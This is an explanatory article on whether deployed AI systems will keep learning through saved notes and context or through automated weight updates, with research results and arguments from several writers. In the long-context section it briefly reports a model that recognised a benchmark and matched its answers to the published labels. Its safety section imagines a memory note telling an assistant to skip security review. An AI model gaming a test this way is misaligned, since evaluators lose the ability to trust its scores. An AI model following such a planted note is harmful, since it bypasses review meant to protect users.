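# Will deployed AI systems keep learning through their context or through changes to their weights?

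## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers set the weights in training and normally don't change them after release. But users want systems that get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does. This is usually called continual learning, which means lasting change in what a system knows or can do, acquired during deployment.

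Developers can let a deployed model keep learning in two broad ways. They can leave the weights fixed and let the system learn from text that it reads, saves and rereads later. Or they can build an automated fine-tuning loop, a pipeline that turns deployment experience into training data, updates the weights and redeploys the model with little human work. Researchers disagree about which of these will account for most of the learning. The answer affects safety as well as performance, because a person can open a file of notes and correct a line, but cannot easily correct a change spread over billions of weights.

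### Training, release and the context window

Training begins with random weights. The network predicts the next token of a passage, a program measures the error, and an algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many such steps, developers adjust the weights further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model towards the behaviour its developer wants. The developer then saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, tests it and releases it. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that this training happens in big chunks before deployment. Telling the model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

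A released model can still adapt within a conversation. If a user pastes in three reports in the house style, the model will usually write the fourth in that style. This is called in-context learning. The model adapts to information in its context window (the text, or other tokens, that it can take into account at one time) without changing its stored weights. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, has a context window of roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels.

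Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower body of material. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, distinguish this from in-context learning. They write the behaviour of an agent (a model that a program runs step by step, with tools for acting) as P(X | θ, C), the probability of an output X given the weights θ and the context C. Every technique for changing what the agent does changes either θ or C, and in-context learning changes only C. When a session ends, the program discards C, and the next session starts with an empty context and the same θ. Nothing from the earlier session carries over unless someone, or the system itself, saved it.

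### Five places to keep one lesson

Suppose a company has an assistant work on its codebase for three months. In the first week, the billing tests fail, and the assistant spends an hour finding out that they pass only when a local copy of the database is already running. By the third month, the company would like the assistant to have also learned something harder to state, such as how its engineers prefer to divide work between modules, which becomes clear only over hundreds of corrections.

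The lesson to start the database first is initially only in the context window. The assistant follows it for the rest of that session, but the next morning, in a new session without that context, it repeats the hour of searching.

Written memory is the easiest remedy: the model saves notes, skill files and documentation as text and reads them again in later sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for the coding assistant Claude Code, describes a working version. People write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, with build commands, conventions and rules. Claude keeps its own notes, called auto memory, in a separate directory for each repository, and decides what to save, such as debugging insights and the architecture of the code. At the start of every session, the program loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25KB of the notes into the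 context window. The lesson about the billing tests becomes one line in a text file, and it works only because the program loads that line into C each time. Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files take up context and the model follows them less well. It also warns that Claude treats both the instructions and the notes as context, not as enforced configuration. If the store is too large to load whole, a search step called retrieval has to pick out the relevant entries.

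A lesson can also be saved as vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes a key vector and a value vector for each token at each attention layer, and uses them to refer back to earlier tokens. The stored vectors are called the KV cache. A provider could save the cache for the company's architecture manual and load it next time, so that the model doesn't have to process the manual again. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, notes that such caches usually keep information only for the current or cached session unless someone explicitly stores them elsewhere. A cache is therefore working memory by default. A saved cache serves much the same purpose as the text, but engineers can't correct it in a text editor.

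The fourth place is an adapter. Developers freeze the model's main weights and train a small set of added ones on records of the assistant's sessions. In the common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. If the training works, the assistant starts the database without a note to prompt it. But as Han and colleagues point out, developers normally leave a LoRA adapter unchanged after training it, so an adapter made in week four holds nothing from week five until somebody trains again. An adapter is also tied to one model. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) counts this as a disadvantage compared with external text, which people can inspect, edit and move to another agent.

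The last option is to fine-tune the main weights themselves. This can change anything the network does, so training on new material can also damage abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A vendor that serves one set of weights to all its customers must also choose between sharing this company's lessons with everyone and maintaining a separate copy of the model.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for modular memory, proposes that experience first enter working memory, then accumulate in long-term memory, and gradually pass into the weights.

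### What counts as continual learning

Subramani, Arike and co-authors (2026) call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. The updates may change its weights, context, memory bank, tools or scaffold (the program that calls the model). They treat whether an agent meets this definition as nearly a yes-or-no question, but how well it learns as a matter of degree. That depends on how constantly the updates come, how efficiently they add useful knowledge and abilities, and whether the agent keeps its earlier abilities.

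Subramani and co-authors treat persistence as a matter of degree, because a lesson has to last only as long as it is useful. An agent that kept one context going through a project of several months would have learned something that mattered, even if the company erased the session at the end. Frequency is also a matter of degree, and learning looks more continual when a larger share of experiences leads to an update and when updates follow soon after small batches of experience. They reserve the word "forgetting" for cases where an update overwrites an earlier ability, as a bad round of fine-tuning can, so a fresh session that reverts what the last one added does not count.

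Sources disagree about whether an agent that only saves notes is learning. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) describes the older academic field as concentrated on models that learn to classify new categories while retaining earlier ones. Transformer equates learning with updating weights, and compares a chatbot with a memory feature to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Xu and colleagues argue more formally that if an agent changes only its context, its weights θ at time t equal those at release, however many notes it has stored. They consider it a category error to call this internalised learning. By contrast, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning does not strictly require continuous gradient updates to the weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also starts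 from a fixed θ, and concludes that since all adaptation must then come through the input, developers should improve the library of skills that supplies it.

Much of this dispute is about whether "learning" refers to the model alone or to the model together with its notes. Xu and colleagues accept that the combination may improve substantially, but deny that the model itself has improved. A company that wants its billing tests to run cares about how the combination performs, and a definition that refers to the system counts learning through either context or weights. Whether notes can capture everything a system could learn from experience is an empirical question under either definition.

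A company that switches to a newer model may get a better assistant even though the old one learned nothing on the job. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI as recent releases. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a harder case, in which Anthropic would train its next model on successful Claude Code sessions and release the result every month. According to the essay, this would keep improving the "world model", the general knowledge in the weights, but would leave out the "world state", the record of the particular situation, which exists only in the KV cache. The monthly model might be better at diagnosing failed tests anywhere and still contain no information about this company's database.

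The line between the two is not sharp. If a vendor shortens the month to a few hours, trains on this company's own sessions and stops selecting the data by hand, midtraining becomes an automated fine-tuning loop. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from the same series as the definition by Subramani and co-authors, describes a halfway arrangement in which a developer keeps the learning agent in-house and releases snapshots of it about as often as the developer can evaluate them thoroughly. At each switch to a new model, the text notes carry over, but someone has to train a new adapter.

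### Legible and bounded updates

Legibility, one of the two properties of an update that matter most for safety, is the degree to which people can read and check what a system has learned and how it reasons. Towards the legible end, *angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a system in which the agent makes an explicit tool call whenever it writes a memory and people can edit the memories however they want. Han and colleagues find that stores outside the model offer the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, while memory in the model's parameters and internal states offers the weakest support for auditing and deletion.

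However, the format alone doesn't determine whether people can check what a model has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that some weight updates could be interpretable, and that stored vectors may correspond to a known piece of text, as they do in Cartridges, a technique that compresses a document into a trained KV cache. Text can also be hard to check when there is too much of it. An engineer can read 25KB of notes in one sitting, but probably nobody will read what several hundred agents write in three months. And people can learn little about a model's reasoning from its notes if it uses latent reasoning, passing its intermediate steps along as internal vectors instead of writing them out in a chain of thought.

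An update is bounded if it can move a system only a limited distance from the checkpoint tested before release. The same essay calls updates unbounded when the agent can drift arbitrarily far from that checkpoint. The developer's tests are evidence about the assistant in use only to the extent that it still resembles the tested version. Three months of training on whatever completes tickets fastest has no built-in limit on how far the assistant can drift.

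A bounded update can still have large effects, and it isn't necessarily easy to undo. An adapter with 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the matrix it modifies can change behaviour a great deal. Deleting text is a quick way to return to the tested checkpoint, but someone has to notice the need first. A single line in the notes telling the assistant to skip security review does damage until someone deletes it. The essay treats boundedness and inscrutability as matters of degree, and considers the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable.

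### What "mainly" would mean

Whether a deployed system learns mainly through its context or its weights can be tested by comparing how much of what it has learned since release would be lost if someone wiped the memory store with how much would be lost if someone reset the weights. This test is original to this reference. Counting updates is a poor alternative, since an assistant may write fifty trivial notes for each useful round of training, and counting bytes is no better.

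In a hypothetical example, the codebase assistant completes 40 of 100 typical tasks from the company's backlog at release and 70 after three months. When the company wipes all saved memory, the score drops to 45. When it restores the memory and resets the weights to the release checkpoint, the score is 65. The assistant loses 25 of the 30 tasks it gained when its memory is wiped, but only 5 when its weights are reset, so it learned mainly through saved memory.

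| Where the lesson is | Does it outlast the session? | Does a wipe remove it? | Does a reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | No | Yes, if the session is still open | No |
| Written memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored vectors | Only if someone saves them | Yes | No, though vectors computed with changed weights may stop working |
| Adapter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main weights | Yes | No | Yes |

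Wiping the store resembles a proposal by Xu and colleagues that benchmarks report an agent's accuracy both with its acquired notes and with the relevant note or rule withheld. They want to find out whether the model has internalised anything. The double test is meant only to show where the learning is stored, which is already known for an assistant with fixed weights, because resetting weights that never changed has no effect.

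The two losses need not add up to the total gain. If the database lesson is in both the notes and an adapter, removing either one lowers performance very little, and only removing both shows that the system had learned it. If fine-tuning has instead taught the assistant to make better use of its notes, wiping the notes and resetting the weights each remove the same gain, so the losses add up to more than the total. Some designs are also hard to classify. Google's Titans architecture, as Transformer describes it, runs a small memory module that updates its own weights as surprising input arrives, while the core model stays frozen. That module could count as either memory or weights, and the result of the test would depend on the choice.

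## The view that context and written memory will be enough

People who expect most learning to happen through context claim that a model with a large window and good notes will do most of what an employer wants from learning on the job, though they don't usually claim that a fixed model can learn everything. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay (2026) is pessimistic about changing the weights, because a month's record of one job is a tiny amount of training data, and developers who train on so little usually get catastrophic forgetting or very small updates. If nobody solves this, HunterJay argues, long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation can still produce a system that functions as if it were learning. The approach is "prosaic" because all of these already exist in some form.

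The argument depends on separating information from intelligence. A model that answers a company's phones needs to know a lot about that company, and notes can supply that information. It may also need to reason better in general, but HunterJay expects that improvement to come only with the next model, which the developer trains in the usual way.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described two kinds of learning that already work. Training gives a model broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning resembles human learning on the job, though it is a little weaker and shorter-term. Together, he said, these "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He added that he didn't know for sure and that there may be gaps. He said Anthropic is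 also working on a single model that learns on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two.

Patel pressed Amodei on video editors, who spend months learning what an audience likes. Amodei replied that a model could read the earlier interviews and the history of edits, and ask the staff questions. He also said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the codebase is already a written memory of the work. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it would mean a model can pick up by reading what takes a person six months to learn. The disagreement is about how much of a job is, or could be, written down. Coding is a favourable case for Amodei's view, and neither man had a measurement for video editing.

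Letta (2025), in *Continual Learning in Token Space*, makes the same case on engineering grounds. Letta builds agents with memory, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Like Xu and colleagues, it describes an agent as a pair of weights and context, but it concludes that updating either one counts as learning. Its objections to updating the weights are practical. Training shared weights on everyone's sessions could leak one customer's private data to another. Reinforcement learning typically returns one number per attempt, whereas a written correction can explain what went wrong. Letta also argues that an agent's memories will outlast any single model, because text carries over from one model to the next. It nevertheless expects developers to distil some text memories into weights eventually, for efficiency. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026), in *Panini*, give an academic version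 of the argument, in which further training is promising but delicate because it entangles knowledge and skills in the weights.

### From one task to the next model

In HunterJay's scheme, the codebase assistant would keep everything it reads and tries during a task in its context window. Before the session closes, it would write short notes and a longer set of documentation. The notes, which HunterJay calls memories, hold what the assistant needs in every later session, such as the company's preference for German or the location of the documentation folder. The documentation is a long account of what the assistant did and found out. A program loads all the notes into each new session, while the documentation stays on disk until the assistant looks something up.

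The next instance starts with the notes and a new task, and it edits any note that turns out to be wrong or out of date. When the vendor releases a better model, the company gives it the same files, and the new model shortens them. It can delete what its training already covered and move details into the documentation. HunterJay observes that if new models arrived every day or every hour, the result would be functionally identical to continual learning.

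Writing the notes is the difficult step. The model has to separate information it gained during the session from information a fresh copy would already have, then predict how that copy will interpret a terse sentence. HunterJay compares this to having a good theory of mind, and thinks this difficulty explains why early memory features were so poor.

A similar problem arises inside a single long task. When the context window is nearly full, the program has the model summarise what has happened and continue from the summary instead of the original text, a process called compaction. The model loses whatever the summary omits, unless it also saved that information to a file. HunterJay regards compaction and memory as functionally the same, because in both cases a model compresses information for a later instance. Developers already train models for compaction, which should also teach them some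 of the skills that memory requires.

Models get better at using written memory with training. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters learned to use ordinary files as memory from task reward alone. A sequel, *Coding Agent Memory Post-training II* (2026), followed a trained 4-billion-parameter model through 65 terminal tasks in which the environment occasionally replaced the context. The model wrote its continuation note 5.2 times per task, compared with 1.7 before training. It read 329 of its 337 notes after exactly one replacement and never read 3 of them. However, the first study confined memory to one episode and one user, and notes that help a model finish its current task may not be useful to anyone later.

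### How much fits in the window

HunterJay estimates how long such a system could run before its notes filled the window. Suppose the window holds 1,000,000 tokens and a task needs 500,000 of them, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If the assistant does 10 tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it adds 10,000 tokens a day:

(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. HunterJay made these numbers up to show how much room there is. He considers the first case close to the worst, because most notes could just point to the documentation. By the time the space runs out, a new model may be available to compress the notes.

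The context window in the example is realistic. *CypherTurn* (2026) lists about 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. It lists 256,000 for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which is too small to hold even the task. But current products load far fewer notes than the example allows. Claude Code loads at most 25KB, or roughly 6,000 tokens at four characters per token, and an assistant writing 10,000 tokens a day would exceed that on its first day. Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files short suggests that space isn't the only constraint.

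The window is also much too small for a raw record of the work. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 1 million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer use, and that eight months would take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months. Amodei's estimate is longer, at days or weeks, because he considers how long a person would take to read a million words. He told Patel that longer windows are an engineering problem, not a research problem. Developers have to train on longer contexts and find enough GPU memory for the KV cache. He said quality may fall on long inputs because a developer trained the model on shorter ones.

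Models use long contexts unevenly, some much more than others. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most scores fell by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, a group including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually, while others dropped sharply. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points over the same interval, but its immediate successor, Opus 4.6, was among the models that declined gradually. Amodei and HunterJay are counting on this sort of progress.

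Length is only part of the difficulty, though. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) mostly held its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions, but on harder ones performance "uniformly crashes". Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. When *LCM* (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 on long inputs, the model recognised a public dataset and matched its answers against the published labels, so the researchers excluded such cases. An assistant on day 49 of HunterJay's schedule would start work with nearly half a million tokens of notes in its context, and a score for finding one sentence in a text of that length is weak evidence of whether it could reconcile all those notes.

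### Keeping the text outside the window

One way past the limit is to keep the text outside the window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only a description of the variable, such as its length and first few characters. It writes code to search and split the text, and the code can call a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary. Intermediate results also stay in variables, and the model receives only a short extract of whatever the code prints. When the code sets a variable named Final, the program returns its value as the answer.

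This lets GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token window, work with inputs of 6 to 11 million tokens. The table gives percentage scores on three tests from the paper: answering research questions from 1,000 documents, adding up labels over a long list (OOLONG), and finding pairs of list items that meet a condition (OOLONG-Pairs). OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, run here with the input saved in a file.

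| Method, using GPT-5 | 1,000 documents (6–11M tokens) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (does not fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the documents, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context window, since OpenCode does slightly better than the recursive model. Recursion matters more on the other two tests, where the answer depends on nearly every item in the list. Without calls to other models, the same system scored only 36.0 on OOLONG and 43.9 on the pairs. GPT-5 on its own scores almost nothing on the pairs, even though the input is short enough for it to read in full. Checking 400 saved notes for contradictions is a similar task, with 79,800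 pairs to compare. The comparison with compaction is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money.

The method cost $0.99 per question on the documents, compared with $0.57 for compaction. A typical run cost less than calling GPT-5 directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled raised the average cost above that of a direct call. Deeper recursion sometimes hurt the weaker Qwen3-Coder, whose programs contained more errors. Training helped here too, as fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved its performance by a median of 28 per cent.

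Recursive models make it more plausible that an assistant could consult months of documentation, but they don't supply that documentation. *Memory Models* (Letta, 2026) groups them with million-token windows and compaction as techniques that extend a single task but are not in themselves continual learning.

### Getting models to write better notes

In the same essay, Letta admits that current models are excellent at using context but don't reliably create context that lasts. Their notes become vague after repeated revision, stay too specific to the original case, or fail to change behaviour consistently in later sessions. Letta blames the training, which mostly rewards a model for finishing the task at hand, such as patching one bug, rather than for noticing which parts of the codebase tend to break.

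The best evidence of the damage comes from *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, agents wrote lessons after each training task, and the accumulated lessons, or "playbook", went into the prompt for later tasks. A playbook raised success on household tasks from 74.9 to 97.5 in one setting, but lowered success by 69.6 points in another. The same model, given the same tasks in three different orders, wrote three different playbooks. Agents using them scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 for an agent with no playbook.

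The agents could not identify which lessons were harmful. One lesson was to always pass a concrete answer when marking a task complete, but many of the tasks called for no answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent wrongly gave an answer on 69.0 per cent of those tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent without them. The component that judged the lessons had tagged this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, but no run without the rule for comparison.

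Pham and colleagues supplied that comparison. They sorted each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and included each block with probability one half on every practice task. If y is the success score and z is 1 when a block is present and 0 when it is absent, the block's average effect is

θ = E[y | z = 1] − E[y | z = 0]

They kept blocks with a positive estimate, then compared the trimmed playbooks with the full ones, and with no playbook, on new practice tasks. Average success was 66.9 with the trimmed playbook, 55.5 with the full one and 54.1 with none. It was 53.8 when the agent picked the lessons. So the harm is largely avoidable, at least for the open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters in the study, if someone has practice tasks with a clear measure of success. A company could build such tasks more easily for billing tests than for its engineers' taste in module design.

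HunterJay would instead train the model to write better notes. After a task, the model writes its memories and documentation, and new instances use them on further tasks. The reward is the combined score of all the instances, less a small penalty for the length of the notes. HunterJay guesses that 89 per cent of these further tasks should be similar to the first, 10 per cent dissimilar and 1 per cent exact repeats. Similar tasks reward lessons that generalise within a job, and dissimilar ones teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Without the penalty, the notes would eventually outgrow the context window. HunterJay sees some risk that the penalty will push models towards dense notes that people find hard to read, and whether people can read the notes matters for the safety of text memory.

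Researchers have tried most parts of this separately, usually after HunterJay's post. In *UMEM*, which appeared shortly before the post, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the "similar tasks" idea. They trained a small model to write notes for a second model with fixed weights, and scored each note on the three questions most similar to the one that prompted it. They raised the score when the note turned a wrong answer into a right one and lowered it when the note did the reverse. If the answer was right with and without the note, they added a bonus for shorter reasoning. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, GPT-5.1 had a success rate of 82.8 per cent with the resulting memory, compared with 61.9 per cent with no memory and 73.1 per cent with the rival system ReMem. With the weaker Qwen3-8B, the average over all the benchmarks rose only from 47.3 to 50.9.

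*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left the first round of note-taking unchanged and trained a model to rewrite the notes every few sessions. The model reads a group of entries along with the sessions behind them and writes a replacement set, so an old entry survives only if the model includes it again. The reward combines success on new tasks with the drop in success when the researchers hide a random share of the entries. A duplicate adds nothing to the reward, because the other copy is still there. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, the agent succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 for UMEM's trained writer and 28.7 with no memory, and it used about a twelfth as much text as UMEM.

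The training carried over unevenly to other environments. Compared with the same pipeline untrained, it added 5.7 points on web navigation and 1.0 on household tasks. The final web score was 52.3, barely above the 52.0 of two simpler methods. *Auto-Dreamer* also documents a case in which the trained model abstracted too much. The agent failed to examine an alarm clock under a lamp after the rewritten notes kept a general procedure for examining objects but dropped the locations of the clock and the lamp. A fact like "start the database first" could be lost in the same way.

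Other systems cover more of the sketch. *Meta-TTL* (2026) repeats the same task and carries only written guidance from one attempt to the next. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) penalises memory growth, and *CMI-Mem* (2026) penalises length, duplicates and empty descriptions such as "lifelong learner". Neither UMEM nor Auto-Dreamer trained its writer against unrelated tasks, and both kept the reading model fixed, so they didn't teach that model when to disregard a note. The results support HunterJay's claim that developers can train for memory quality automatically, but they come from short streams of benchmark tasks, not from months in one job.

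### Notes that turn up in the wrong place

A correct note can still do harm if the model applies it where it doesn't belong. In HunterJay's example, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, but Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that tests for this, includes more serious cases, such as a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in facial aesthetic surgery.

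*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the effect in an experiment on shopping recommendations. On a scale from 0 to 1, each relevant piece of information about the customer raised the appropriateness of the response by 0.023, and each irrelevant piece lowered it by 0.034. At those rates, two irrelevant pieces cancel out about three relevant ones. An irrelevant note about a summer candle almost never changed which products the model recommended, but it still lowered appropriateness by 0.029 because the model used part of its search to look for candles.

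Better retrieval would remove some of this, but a memory on the right subject may still be outdated, valid only in another setting, or contradicted by better evidence in the current conversation (*Memadapter*, 2026). The assistant's note about the local database is relevant whenever the billing tests fail, even after the engineers have moved those tests to a server and the note is out of date. HunterJay's dissimilar tasks would teach a model to ignore the apples, but handling the database note requires practice with memories that were once true. HunterJay does propose training models to edit stale memories.

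### Skills that are hard to write down

Even accurate notes in the right place may not be enough to give a model a difficult skill. In a reply to HunterJay, the commenter Nesov accepts that a KV cache could in principle hold a skill as well as weights can, but doubts that current training is producing models that acquire difficult skills this way. A model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but it can't learn to play as well as the best humans that way from a similar amount of experience. Nesov expects models to have the same trouble becoming fluent in a new theory that a project is still developing. Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that this kind of learning requires the weights to change.

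HunterJay answers that Claude can already play a made-up game to some extent from written rules and a few examples, and that if it recorded its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next instance would play better. HunterJay argues that this cycle could continue as models got better at diagnosing their own failures. Nesov regards most of this as looking things up with skills the model already has. Neither cites an experiment in which a model with fixed weights used its own notes to keep improving at an unfamiliar game until it could match an expert.

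## The view that the weights will have to change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that context cannot support the most demanding kind of learning, in which a system builds new fields of knowledge on top of other new fields and nobody supplies the answers. His examples of such learning include AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, and a person twenty years into a new career. Both change their parameters (synapses, in the person's case) as they learn, and keep building on what they learned earlier.

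Others want weight updates because they think much of what people learn in an ordinary job is lost when they pass it on through notes.

### Building new fields on new fields

Byrnes begins with Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a data center. He imagines a country of human geniuses sealed off from the world for 100 years, with a virtual reality to live in. In that time they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Humanity has already done something similar, since people invented language, mathematics and science without being given the results. To match this, a group of language models would need to acquire new ways of thinking about a subject, which Byrnes calls knowledge, in addition to keeping track of information.

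Byrnes is sure that a model with fixed weights could not understand, criticise and extend a science wildly different from anything in its training data, even with a giant textbook of it in the context window. The ideas in such a book would all be new to the model and would depend on one another. A century of sealed research would fill many such books, each relying on the ones before it.

Byrnes accepts that a model with fixed weights can use in-context learning to reproduce a small number of weight updates, but not that it can reproduce millions of them. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict the moves of a second network while that network learns an Atari game from scratch, then freezes the transformer and lets it play on. Byrnes doubts that the transformer's activations alone could reproduce what happened when the second network's weights changed over millions of steps, and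 he doesn't think that written reasoning before each move would help. He mentions a 2022 paper by Laskin and colleagues that reports something similar, but hesitates to take it at face value.

If all this is right, the understanding has to enter the weights, because the context cannot hold it in a form the model can use. But Byrnes doesn't expect automated fine-tuning to succeed either. He doesn't think a system of language models could invent and develop a rich new science through any form of continual learning. There is no training data for a field that doesn't exist yet, and nobody has said what objective the updates should optimise. So he agrees with advocates of weight updates that the weights have to change, but many of them are more hopeful than he is that changing them would be enough.

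The claim about the textbook is the weakest part of the argument because it rests mostly on intuition. Leading models' scores collapsed on PredicateLongBench's harder questions, which gives the claim some support, but those inputs were synthetic puzzles, not a new science. Subramani and co-authors offer a thought experiment about Talkie, a language model trained only on old texts. They expect that a developer would get useful scientific ideas from Talkie much more easily by training it on modern data than by giving it a 10-million-token context window filled with modern discoveries.

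Most people would probably share that expectation, but the comparison is uneven because a modern training corpus is far larger than 10 million tokens. The trained version of Talkie would learn from more data, as well as storing what it learned in a different place. A fairer test would give both versions the same 10 million tokens. HunterJay's worry that training works poorly on small amounts of data would then count against learning through the weights.

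Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on centuries of research. He says that models have two excellent memories, the knowledge in their weights and the text in their context window, but no way to move what is in the context into the weights. Like Transformer, he compares this to amnesia, but he adds that human patients can still improve at motor skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror, without remembering the practice, whereas a model with fixed weights retains no such improvement.

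Knoche grants that large context windows with good retrieval might be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But he suspects that in-context learning only recombines representations the model already has, while training could form new ones. He thinks weight-based learning may be closer than people assume, and points to Google's Titans and its successor Hope, which update some of their own weights while processing input.

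### Notes on notes, and ordinary jobs

HunterJay's argument that a model can keep improving through its own notes also applies here. One commenter on Byrnes's argument imagines a system that fills a database with the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet, and asks why this wouldn't be real learning. Byrnes replies, in effect, that storing knowledge is the easy part. He writes that no system of scratchpads could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

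Human science gives some support to each side. Scientists build on notes, in the form of papers and textbooks, but a student needs years to become able to use those papers, and the student's brain changes during that time. In HunterJay's scheme, the corresponding change comes when the developer trains the next model. If that model's training data includes work based on the notes, the system only needs the notes for the months between releases. This answers the sealed data center argument without refuting Byrnes, since the weights still change. The remaining dispute is about how much new understanding a system needs between releases.

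In most jobs the answer may be very little. The codebase assistant has to know about a database and a few hundred decisions by its engineers, all within a discipline its training covered thoroughly. Byrnes himself thinks models are good at imitating a person who has spent a month studying introductory category theory, which has plenty of textbooks. His argument is about subjects missing from the training data, and only the details of a company's billing system are unfamiliar.

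Patel disagrees about ordinary jobs. In a June 2025 essay on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten and complained mainly that they never got better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who then tries to play Charlie Parker cold. He found that a model writing an essay with him gave good suggestions after about four paragraphs of corrections, but lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because compaction had removed the reason for it.

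The saxophone is a slightly unfair example, because playing it is a motor skill, which text conveys badly, and the student starts from nothing. Patel's essay-writing is better evidence because the whole job is text. The model did learn his preferences from context within a session, but it didn't carry them over to the next one. Better notes might fix that, and the models he used are now well over a year old. Patel replies in the same essay that condensing such tacit experience into a summary will be brittle outside software.

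Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. Patel had argued that reinforcement learning is nothing like the way his editors improve. Greenblatt thinks it could be quite similar, since people notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. He thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but that these are differences of degree. He also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning instead.

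*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, includes such a loop, as a co-author noted in reply. Its fictional developer fine-tunes its model every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. A critic of Byrnes who had long argued that in-context learning would fall short would now also weakly bet on periodic fine-tuning, in a slightly cleverer form.

### From finished sessions to a new checkpoint

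An automated fine-tuning loop begins with trajectories, which are full records of what an agent did on a task, including the request, each command it ran, what the computer returned and how the user responded. The codebase assistant produces them every day. The pipeline leaves some out, such as calls in which the model only tidied its own notes.

Next, the pipeline has to determine how each trajectory should change the model. If an engineer rewrote the assistant's code, the pipeline can treat the new version as a demonstration and use supervised fine-tuning to make each of its tokens more probable. If the engineer only complained, or the tests passed, a program can convert that feedback into a score. Reinforcement learning then makes actions from high-scoring attempts more probable and actions from low-scoring attempts less probable. Some newer methods also try to use the content of written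 corrections, which, as Letta noted, a single score leaves out.

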